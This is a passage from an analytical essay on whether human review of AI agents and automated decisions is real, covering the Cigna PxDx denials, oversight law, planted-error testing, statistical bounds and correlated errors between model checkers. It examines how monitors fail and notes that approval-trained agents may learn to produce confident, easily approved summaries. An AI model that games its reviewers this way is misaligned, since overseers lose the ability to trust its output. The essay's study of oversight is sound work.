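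According to company documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to open a file. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed. A former Cigna doctor described signing 50 denials in ten seconds.

The 1.2-second average covers only denied claims; ProPublica could not establish how many claims PxDx approved. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. It says PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the review comes after treatment, so nobody is refused care.

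One of the denials was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. This case shows that the system could reject a valid claim, but not how often it did.

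### The lawsuit over PxDx

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd dismissed some of their claims and let others continue (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The insurance plan promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that PxDx kept this promise because doctors control it. The judge disagreed, finding that the plan's wording does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (Hilton, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, 2025).

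The ruling decided only whether the conduct the patients alleged would break the law, not whether the doctors had actually failed to review claims. The judge also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, according to Courthouse News. Three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the lawsuit is named, lost their remaining claims after a Cigna medical officer stated that PxDx had not processed their cases. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims violated the federal law on employee benefits.

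The case is far from a verdict. In their *Joint Stipulation and (Proposed) Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, the two remaining named plaintiffs and Cigna proposed a 29 October deadline for the brief asking the court to certify a class, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other patients. The schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. A parallel class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

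### What the doctors lacked

If ProPublica's account is right, the doctors mainly lacked time. If a proper review of a claim takes five minutes, 300,000 claims would take 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 74 doctors. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team designed the system, told ProPublica that manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and would require hiring many more medical directors.

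The doctors also worked without the patients' medical records. Two former Cigna doctors said that the claims marked for denial lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender. A doctor who saw only a mismatch between a test and a diagnosis code could do no more than confirm what the software had already found.

Finally, the doctors had little realistic chance of rejecting a denial. They presumably had the authority, but Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared, and anyone who stopped to open files would have fallen behind. Cigna also couldn't count on patients to expose mistakes, because it expected only 5% of them to appeal.

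An office that uses agents can check for the same problems by asking how long a review takes, what material the reviewer can open, and what happens to a reviewer who refuses to approve the work. Good answers are necessary but not enough, because the radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment had the images in front of them and were free to disagree.

### How the law defines real review

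Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of systems the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

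These duties do not apply yet. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act's list includes AI that helps judges decide cases, but not a law firm's drafting agent or a company's reconciliation agent. The Act might not have covered PxDx either, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Cigna insists that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm".

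UK data protection law avoids that gap because its rules apply to decisions rather than technologies. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose relevant provisions have applied since February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. If such a decision has a legal or similarly serious effect on someone, the organisation must tell them about it and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention. Decisions that use health data face tighter limits.

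The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has advised that reviewers need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and that they should weigh it alongside other information. A reviewer who signed 50 denials in ten seconds would almost certainly fail this test. But the law sets no minimum review time, and it applies only to decisions about people, so it does not cover a journal entry or a legal brief.

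Under a US law passed by Congress in 2016, software that advises clinicians can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other things, clinicians can independently review the basis of its recommendations and so need not rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies this condition. Its current guidance, revised in January 2026, asks developers to explain the software's logic, the data and studies behind it, and any missing patient information. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify for the exemption, because a clinician would have no time to check it.

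The FDA's condition is useful because it requires the evidence to reach the clinician in a form she can examine. But it tests the software and its intended use, so a product can meet it even if the doctors who buy it never read the explanation. Neither the FDA nor the European and British laws require an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch, so an office could comply and still miss most errors.

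### Reviewing a plan instead of each step

In Anthropic's figures, Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests, so asking people about fewer, larger decisions may lead to more real review.

The two rates measure how often users refuse, not how many errors they catch. A user may reject a sound plan after thinking of a better idea. At a 3% refusal rate, someone who answers 50 requests in a session rejects 1.5 of them on average, compared with an average of 0.39 refusals for one plan. But reviewing plans is useful because one refusal can prevent a whole series of bad steps. Reviewing single requests also can't protect users who have switched the requests off, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

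An AI agent's plan for closing the June books might treat every unexplained difference under $100 as a bank fee. An accountant who reviews the plan can reject that rule once, instead of having to notice it in 60 separate entries. But she can't catch a supplier payment with swapped digits at this stage, because the plan contains no entries yet.

The agent may also depart from the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. An office that relies on plans therefore needs a gate that compares each action with the approved plan and stops the agent when they differ. The office also has to check the finished figures.

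### Doing the work again without seeing the answer

A reviewer who has seen an answer tends to accept it, so in independent re-performance the reviewer redoes the work without seeing the answer first. Auditors have long used this method to test a company's controls. An auditor who redoes a bank reconciliation and gets the same figure as the company has a second piece of evidence for that figure, rather than only the company's figure and a signature.

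A version that takes less work is to have the reviewer record a view before the agent's answer appears. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this and note that it also creates a record others can audit. An accountant could write down a rough estimate of unpaid customer bills before she sees the agent's. If she expected $20,000 and the agent proposes $75,000, she has a reason to ask why. Her rough figure would not expose a small error, however.

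Pharmacies and hospital wards use an independent double check for dangerous drugs. Suppose a child weighs 12 kg and needs 15 mg of a drug per kilogram. The correct dose is 180 mg, but the first person writes 810 mg. A colleague who starts from the weight and the prescription will get 180 mg. If she instead receives the finished calculation, she may only confirm that the label also shows 810 mg.

If two reviewers each catch 80% of errors and work independently, 4% of errors escape both (0.2 × 0.2). If the second just confirms what the first decided, 20% escape, the same as with one reviewer. This second pattern happens easily. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched nurses give medicines in a children's hospital. Hardly any of the required double checks were independent, because the first nurse usually shared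 her result with the second. The researchers found no clear reduction in errors where the hospital required double checks.

This evidence comes from hospital wards rather than from people who review agents, and most of it concerns checks that were not independent. It suggests that a firm should use software to keep the two judgments separate, for instance by hiding the agent's figure until the reviewer has entered her own. Similarly, Article 14 of the AI Act generally forbids acting on a remote facial recognition match until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

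### Linking every figure to its evidence

Re-performance is slow, and reviewers spend much of their time finding the right document. If each figure in a report links to the line of the invoice or contract that supports it, a reviewer can open the source immediately. However, a set of small experiments with agents gives reason for caution about this approach.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking an agent that searches the web. In the first experiment, 12 employees of a large technology company used the agent's normal display, which lists its steps with screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six attempts, the agent estimated the youth price because it couldn't find it, and only three participants noticed.

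The researchers then tried different summaries with 12 people, most of whom had taken part before. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, people recognized about 39% of the wrong answers as wrong. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognized about 65%, though the two summaries were tested on different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable.

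For the last experiment, the researchers combined that list with highlighted evidence and links to the relevant steps and websites. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts below follow from the published averages:

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
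| Correct answers rejected by mistake, of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display made checking faster but didn't help people catch more errors, and those who missed an error felt more confident. Twelve participants are too few to settle the question, and none was a professional checking work in their own field. Still, anyone who sells linked evidence as a safeguard should have to show that it helps reviewers catch more errors.

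The design of the display may explain part of the result. When the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick. A firm could avoid this by having a fixed program read the source document and assign the marks. The program could mark a link as confirmed only if the ledger amount matches the invoice amount, and leave other links unmarked. The reviewer would also need to know what the agent looked for and failed to find, which no link to a supporting document can show.

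### Limiting how much one person reviews

The paid testers in Anthropic's study caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and sharing long jobs among several people. They base these recommendations on automation research and do not test them on people who oversee agents.

Medical laboratories offer a precedent for limiting how much one person reviews in a day. US rules forbid a technician to screen more than 100 slides for cancer cells in a day. That maximum is not a target, and laboratories must set lower limits for individuals whose performance calls for them. The rule shows that a regulator can set a cap, though it doesn't prove that one would help accountants.

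A firm could work out how many cases a reviewer can handle by timing careful reviews. If a proper check takes six minutes and a reviewer can concentrate for five hours a day, the limit is 50 cases a day. The firm has to hold any cases beyond that until someone has time to review them, because releasing them unread would make matters worse.

Time records can also show when review has become a formality. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether reviewers slow down when the agent's work gets more complex, and whether they ask for more information when more is at stake. Cigna kept similar records but used them to show doctors how fast they were clearing cases. A manager could have used the same records to notice that nobody was opening the files.

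### Planted errors

A firm can test whether reviewers notice errors by planting some and counting how many they find. Timing reviews shows only how long a document was open.

Airports test baggage screeners this way. Software adds the image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of an ordinary bag. If the screener reports it, the system reveals that it was a test. Otherwise, it records a miss. The airport gets a catch rate for each screener without putting anything dangerous on the belt. Mitchell and colleagues propose testing reviewers of agents' output the same way, and giving those who miss too much a break, a different task or retraining. Anthropic's study with the paid testers was similar, with one planted command per person.

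Suppose a firm plants 20 errors in an agent's reconciliations over a month and a reviewer finds 12. Her estimated catch rate is 12/20, or 60%. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/20), about 11 percentage points, and the 95% Wilson confidence interval, which suits small samples, runs from about 39% to 78%. If the agent also made 50 real errors that month and she caught them at the same rate, she would miss about 20, or between 11 and 31 across the range of the interval.

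Twenty planted errors are enough to expose a reviewer who hardly looks, but too few to rank two conscientious ones. A reviewer who finds 15 of the 20 may be no better than one who finds 12. If the firm planted 200 errors and the second reviewer found 120, the 95% confidence interval for the share she catches would narrow to about 53% to 67%.

The real catch rate could also lie outside the interval, because planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. People can plant only the errors they think of, and they tend to choose familiar ones, such as a missing line or a wrong date. An agent's own error may be entirely consistent with the rest of its work, as when it follows the wrong rule all year. Planted errors can also contain signs that they are artificial. In Panda's test on company accounts, the language model that had found every error caught fewer once the altered figures no longer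 had odd decimals.

Planting errors also makes errors more common, and people search better when they find something now and then. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. It is worth continuing to plant errors, since this may keep reviewers alert. But the catch rate from a week with many planted errors will probably be too high for a week with none.

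A firm can make the test fairer by planting copies of real agent errors that re-performance exposed. It must also keep planted errors from reaching the court or the ledger, most safely by planting them in copies of documents or by having a program block a document's release until the program has removed them all. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may misuse the scores. Reviewers who fear the scores may also learn to spot the planted errors instead of reading the work.

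### Whether full review defeats the purpose

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that any single measure is enough, because they think overseeing agents weakens the skills oversight requires. A lawyer who no longer drafts briefs, for example, gets less practice at noticing a weak argument. Careless approvals may even make the agent worse. If developers treat approval as a sign of success and train the agent on it, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve.

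Loss of skill is a well-known problem in aviation, and lawyers and accountants are probably susceptible too. But the paper argues a position, and much of its evidence comes from older forms of automation, students' essays and users' self-reports. It doesn't show how fast an experienced accountant loses the ability to catch errors, or whether regular practice without the agent would prevent the loss.

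In a preprint about policing, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) make a more basic objection. They argue that to find an error in an analysis, a reviewer must already know the right analysis or work it out. She hasn't verified anything unless she does this, which makes the agent unnecessary. An organisation therefore can't have both the full time savings and meaningful oversight.

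Some work takes about as much effort to review properly as to do. If an agent summarises a 400-page case file, the only sure way to find out whether it left out an important letter is to read all 400 pages. Other answers are easier to check than to produce. A lawyer may search for hours for a case that supports her argument, but if an agent finds one, she can read the relevant part in ten minutes.

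The comparison can be written down. If *T* is the time to do the work by hand, *a* the time to instruct the agent, *v* the time for a proper review and *s* the share of outputs that get one, the agent saves time only if

*a* + *sv* < *T*.

Suppose a reconciliation takes 30 minutes by hand and the agent needs two minutes of instruction. If a reviewer re-performs every reconciliation, each one takes 32 minutes in total, so the firm loses time, as Relins and Birks predict. Comparing each line with the bank statement instead might take eight minutes, or ten in total. Re-performing only one reconciliation in ten would bring the average down to five minutes, but the other nine would be released without this check.

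The usual reply is to match the review to the stakes. The accountant with 20,000 ledger entries and 50 hours a month could spend 25 hours re-performing the 100 entries that would do the most harm if wrong, at 15 minutes each. She could spend another 20 hours reviewing 400 doubtful entries, at three minutes each, and the last five hours re-performing 20 entries picked at random from the rest. Fixed rules would have to handle everything else, and they would miss some errors.

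Relins and Birks reject this reply too, because the stakes of a document can change after it is written. A summary of a police incident looks like routine paperwork until a supervisor uses it to decide whether a child needs protection. Small errors also add up. In a ledger, 2,000 misfiled expenses of $40 come to $80,000, though none would deserve a review on its own.

Their point weakens the reply but doesn't defeat it. A firm usually knows in advance that a brief will go to a court or that a figure will appear in the annual report, so it can judge the stakes better than a police force can. It should still review a document again when someone reuses it for a more serious purpose, such as when a lawyer copies an internal memo into a filing. The random sample helps catch small errors that add up, because a mistake repeated in 2,000 of 20,000 entries has about an 88% chance of appearing among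 20 random picks (1 − 0.9²⁰).

A firm may have to give up the time savings on the few outputs that need full re-performance. The agent can still be useful as a check on the reviewer's own work. A pharmacist who calculates a child's dose before seeing the agent's figure spends as long as she always did, but she stays in practice, and comparing the two figures may reveal a mistake in hers.

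## Whether a near-zero rate of escaped errors can be shown

A hospital that wants to release an agent's doses without a pharmacist's review has to know how often a wrong dose would go undetected over thousands of patients. Checking a single dose shows only whether that dose is right. A test over many cases can put an upper limit on the rate of undetected errors, but the limit never reaches zero, and lowering it tenfold takes about ten times as many cases.

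### What a run of clean cases shows

Suppose a firm tests a system on *n* independent cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that errs on average once in 10,000 cases has about a 90% chance of making no errors in a test of 1,000. However long the test, a system with a low enough error rate above zero would usually pass it, so no finite test can prove that the rate is zero.

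The test can still rule out high rates. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't reject solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
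|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

The first two rows match the case counts at which Utah's prescription pilot reduces review. At the first count, the pilot ends advance review, but even a perfect record would not rule out a rate of 12 wrong renewals per 1,000. At the second, it cuts review to a sample, but even a perfect record would not rule out 2.4 per 1,000.

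If one error escapes during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 cases. The firm has to restart the count if it repairs the fault, because the earlier cases tested a different system.

The cases also have to be independent. If errors affect whole files of ten ledger entries at a time, 30,000 entries without an error count as only 3,000 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 1,000. The same problem arises if a firm draws all its test cases from one client, whose invoices may be unusually easy for the agent.

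Most importantly, the rule of three holds only if somebody checks every case and would notice any error in it. If the checkers notice only a share *s* of the errors, the bound becomes 3/(*sn*). If they notice 60%, 30,000 cases with no errors found support a claim of only 1 in 6,000, and the firm needs 50,000 such cases to reach 1 in 10,000. Redoing the work would catch more errors, but at 15 minutes a case, 30,000 cases would take 7,500 hours, or almost four years for one accountant.

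*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers a much stricter requirement, flight software that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. A tester would have to run one copy for more than a million years on average, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to observe one failure. A firm that wants to show an error rate of 1 in 10,000 can find enough cases, but its difficulty is the cost of establishing the right answer to each one.

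### Calibrating a threshold on labelled cases

When a gate releases only outputs with a high enough reliability score, the rate that matters is the share of released outputs that are wrong. Conformal risk control is a family of methods for choosing the score threshold so that this share stays below a target. The name comes from a 2024 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues, which followed related work by Bates and colleagues in 2021.

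Kotte applies the idea to language models roughly as follows:

1. Collect cases like those the system will handle, and label each with the right answer.
2. Run the system on them, and record each output's score and whether it was wrong.
3. Start with the strictest threshold. Count the outputs it would release and the errors among them, and calculate an upper bound on the error rate.
4. If the bound meets the target, try the next lower threshold. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

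Suppose that a firm wants at most 1% of released outputs to be wrong and gets these results:

| Threshold | Outputs released | Wrong | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.90 | 2,000 | 9 | 0.45% | 0.8% |
| 0.85 | 3,000 | 24 | 0.8% | 1.1% |

The firm should use 0.90. At 0.85 the observed rate is still under 1%, but the sample doesn't rule out a true rate slightly above 1%.

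The order of the search matters because a firm that tries hundreds of thresholds and keeps whichever looks best will sometimes pick one that passed by luck. An earlier version of Kotte's program searched without the stopping rule, and Kotte had to correct it.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) calibrates two thresholds for an AI judge that checks factual answers. If the judge's confidence is too low, it searches the web and tries again, and if its confidence is still too low, it abstains. Because the thresholds are chosen from many candidate pairs, the paper also reports a cautious version that divides the permitted chance of a false guarantee by the number of pairs. With 10,000 pairs and a permitted chance of 5%, even an error-free calibration set would have to be about four times as large as it would without this division.

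### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee limits the average error rate over cases similar to the labelled ones. If a firm releases 2,000 outputs under a 1% target, about 20 of them may be wrong without violating the guarantee. A lawyer about to sign a brief can't tell from the guarantee whether hers is one of the 20.

An acceptable average can also hide a high error rate on a particular kind of work. Suppose 95% of released outputs are routine, with an error rate of 0.5%, and the other 5% are unusual, with an error rate of 10%. The overall rate is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.975%, which meets the target. If the unusual cases are the large transactions or the patients with several illnesses, most of the harm may come from them. A firm can calibrate each kind of case separately, but it then needs enough labelled examples of each, which are hard to collect for unusual cases.

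A guarantee at 95% confidence also allows a 5% chance that the labelled cases were unusually easy and the chosen threshold misses the target.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) argues that a long-run average failure rate is the wrong guarantee for a regulated organisation. Its example is a hospital that has agreed to keep failures below 5% of the answers it releases. If the failures come in the first month, a good record over the rest of the year doesn't undo them. The paper's method updates the evidence after every output and limits the failure rate on that hospital's answers at all times, not just on average across hospitals or over time.

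The limit is the target plus an allowance for chance. The allowance shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of answers released, so cutting it tenfold takes about a hundred times as many answers. It may shrink fast enough for a 5% cap, but a hospital that wants at most 1 error in 10,000 answers would wait a very long time for the allowance to become small compared with that target.

The method also counts only the failures that a fixed program detects, such as a dose outside its limits or a drug that conflicts with a recorded illness. It may therefore count a normal dose as a success even when an illness missing from the patient's record makes that dose dangerous. Khosravi and Huo say that harms outside the program's scope need other safeguards, but a hospital manager who sees only the 5% figure could easily miss that it excludes those harms.

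### How many outputs the system must withhold

A good threshold can't make a poor model reliable without withholding many of its outputs. The minimum follows from counting where the errors go. Let *m* be the model's error rate before any gate, *a* the target for released outputs, and *w* the share withheld. The system releases a share 1 − *w*, and at most *a*(1 − *w*) of all outputs may be released errors. The withheld pile can contain at most *w* errors, if everything in it is wrong. All the errors have to be in one place or the other, so

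*m* ≤ *a*(1 − *w*) + *w*.

Rearranging gives the abstention floor:

*w* ≥ (*m* − *a*)/(1 − *a*).

If 5% of outputs are wrong and the target error rate among released outputs is 0.1%, the system must withhold at least 0.049/0.999, or about 4.9%, of all outputs. In a batch of 10,000 outputs with 500 errors, it would withhold 491 of the errors and release the other 9,509 outputs, including the nine remaining errors.

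The system can meet the target by withholding 491 outputs only if all of them are wrong. If half of the outputs it withholds are wrong, it has to withhold about 980, and people have to handle them all.

Real scores fall well short of perfect ranking. Kotte tested six kinds of score on open models. The best general-purpose score came from asking the model the same question ten times and counting how often it repeated its original answer. On the question-answering tests, a right answer scored higher than a wrong one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores. On a set of science questions, it did so only 60% of the time. The models were fairly small, so better ones may produce better scores. But a model that repeats the same misreading ten times will always look reliable by this measure.

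Before paying for a gate, a firm can calculate the minimum share of the agent's work it will have to withhold. If an agent gets 20% of reconciliations wrong and the target is 0.1%, the firm will have to withhold at least 19.9% of them, whichever gate it buys. The underlying theory is well established. Kotte traces it to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to answer and to a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener.

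### How the choice of formula changes the sample size

The number of labelled cases also depends heavily on the formula for the upper bound. Suppose that a firm wants 90% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 released outputs are wrong, and finds no errors in its sample. With the formulas in Kotte's preprint and the exact binomial test, it would need:

| Method | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|
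| Exact binomial test | about 2,300 |
| Kotte's betting method | about 4,600 |
| Bernstein bound | about 7,000 |
| Hoeffding bound | about 1.5 million |

The exact test applies when each output is either right or wrong. If the true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding no errors in *n* outputs would fall below 10% at *n* = ln(0.1)/ln(0.999), or about 2,300. This is the rule of three with 90% confidence instead of 95%.

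The Hoeffding bound works for any score between 0 and 1, including partial credit for a form with some fields right. It pays for this by allowing for the widest possible spread of results. In Kotte's version, the bound is the observed rate plus

√(ln(2/*δ*)/(2*n*)),

where *δ* is the permitted chance of a false guarantee, here 0.1. Setting this margin to 0.001 gives *n* ≈ 1.5 million. The margin shrinks with the square root of *n*, whereas the exact bound shrinks with *n* itself.

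At a loose target of 10%, the same two methods need about 22 and 150 error-free cases, so the choice hardly matters, but it matters a great deal at the strict targets that regulated work requires. A vendor who says that certifying an error rate of 1 in 1,000 is impossible may be using the wrong formula. No vendor can certify that rate with only 300 cases.

### When the data change

All these calculations assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones. Kotte tested this assumption by calibrating a threshold on one dataset and using it on another. For example, a threshold calibrated on finding names in news reports might be used for finding names in online posts. In 14 of 16 such transfers, the error rate among released outputs exceeded the 10% target.

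These tests were severe. The models' error rates on the new data were 40% to 84%, so by the floor formula the gate would have had to withhold at least 33% to 82% of the outputs. An agent's error rate is unlikely to rise this much when a company adds a second bank account. The result still shows that an old threshold gives little protection, because the gate kept releasing outputs despite the higher error rates.

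Kotte reports that adjusting the threshold as errors appear, an approach Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, also failed in 14 of the 16 transfers, whatever the size of the adjustments. That finding needs confirmation because the preprint's adjustment formula lowers the threshold after an error, which would release more outputs instead of fewer. The formula may be a misprint. Kotte is the preprint's only author and lists no institution. Kotte plans to release the code on publication, and until then outsiders can check the proofs but not the experiments.

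A stricter monitor, which also gets feedback on whether the withheld outputs were right, stayed within the target on all of the same 16 transfers. It released outputs only when there was enough evidence to do so, and on easier data it released 65% to 97% of them. Kotte also proves that no method can give this guarantee under arbitrary change if it gets feedback only on the outputs it releases.

Many offices would have the opposite gap, because people look at the withheld cases to finish the work but nobody checks the released ones. To notice a change in its data, an office therefore has to keep checking a random sample of released cases. If the error rate among them has risen to 2%, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error, but a sample that small would usually miss a rise from 0.01% to 0.1%.

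### When the model changes

A new model invalidates the old certificate even if the data stay the same. Khosravi and Huo explain that an update changes both the scores and the errors, so a score of 0.9 from the new model may not mean what it did before. The new model can make fewer errors overall but more among the outputs that score above the old threshold.

A firm can reuse its labelled cases to calibrate the new version. This takes little work if a program can compare each answer with the one on file, as it can for an amount or an account number. For legal research, a person would have to read the new answers. The firm should also set some cases aside, because if its staff adjust the instructions until the agent passes a familiar set of cases, its results on that set no longer predict how it will do on others.

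Gathering enough evidence can take longer than the model stays in use. A company with 20,000 ledger entries a month would have to check every entry for six weeks, and find no escaped errors, to support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. If its vendor changes the model every month, the company never finishes. It can ask the vendor for a fixed version, run a model on its own computers, or accept a weaker claim.

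### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Two checks together might be shown to be good enough even when one alone can't be. The earlier two-check formula made a tiny rate of escaped errors look easy to reach because it assumed that the gate and the reviewer miss errors independently.

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable in the same way, by having separate teams write versions of a program and letting the versions vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After passing 200 acceptance tests, each ran on one million further inputs.

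Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at the observed rates, this would have happened on about 127 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

The students had made the same mistakes separately. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the students' mathematics, not to an unclear specification. People who work separately can still make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others.

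The experiment used one short program and mostly inexperienced programmers, and supporters of the voting method disputed it. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of these supporters of misdescribing the work. Butler and Finelli report that experiments by other researchers confirmed the main result. They conclude that nobody can calculate the joint reliability of several versions by multiplying their individual failure probabilities, but not that using several versions is useless.

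### Language models that make the same mistakes

Models from different companies may still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random.

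This is the chance that, when both models are wrong, comparing their answers doesn't reveal the error. Suppose an agent and a checking model each work out which account an expense belongs to. If they choose different wrong accounts, the disagreement raises a warning, but if they choose the same wrong account, the error goes undetected and the answer appears confirmed.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. Kim and colleagues report that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about more capable models. A firm that upgrades both its agent and its checker may therefore get fewer errors but a less independent check.

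More recent work puts a number on the loss. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it follows from it. The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's errors tell nothing about another's, and 1 means that they always err together. In the main test, *φ* was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6.

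All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, but they were wrong on 29 of those. People also disagree on many of the items, so some of these errors are debatable, and a question about a bank balance would have a clearer answer. Still, a firm that passes whatever all its models accept should expect some shared mistakes to get through.

*φ* depends on which models share the work. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or the style of the instructions did not remove the shared errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82.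 That range probably overstates how correlated their errors would be when checking documents, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, objects that such figures depend on what counts as independence. Two models that both pass easy questions and fail hard ones will agree more than chance predicts, even if they have nothing else in common. That is a good reason not to blame every correlation on shared training, but an error that two checks miss still escapes and can harm the patient or investor, whatever the reason both missed it.

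### The two-check example with shared blind spots

In the earlier batch of 1,000 reconciliations with 20 errors, the gate caught 90% of the errors and the reviewer caught 80%, and an error escaped only if both missed it. If their misses were independent, an average of 0.4 errors would escape per batch.

Now suppose that one of the 20 errors is of a kind that neither can see, such as an expense in a plausible but wrong account. Keep the overall catch rates the same. The gate misses two errors in total, so it misses one of the other 19, and the reviewer misses three of the other 19. If those misses are independent, the expected number that escape is

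1 + 19 × (1/19) × (3/19) ≈ 1.16.

This is almost three times the earlier figure, although neither check has become worse. Catching more of the 19 visible errors, or adding a third check with the same blind spot, could lower it by at most 0.16.

The same example works with a correlation. If the gate catches a share *g* of the errors and the reviewer a share *r*, the share that both miss is

(1 − *g*)(1 − *r*) + *φ*√(*g*(1 − *g*)*r*(1 − *r*)).

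With *g* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.8, this is 0.02 + 0.12*φ*.

| Correlation between misses | Share of errors both miss | Errors that escape in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 4.4% | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 6.8% | 1.4 |
| 0.67 | 10% | 2.0 |

In the last row, the reviewer misses every error the gate misses, so reading all 1,000 files catches no additional errors. With a correlation of 0.4, like the one between different language models, more than three times as many errors would escape as the formula that assumes independence predicts.

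### Which checks are likely to fail separately

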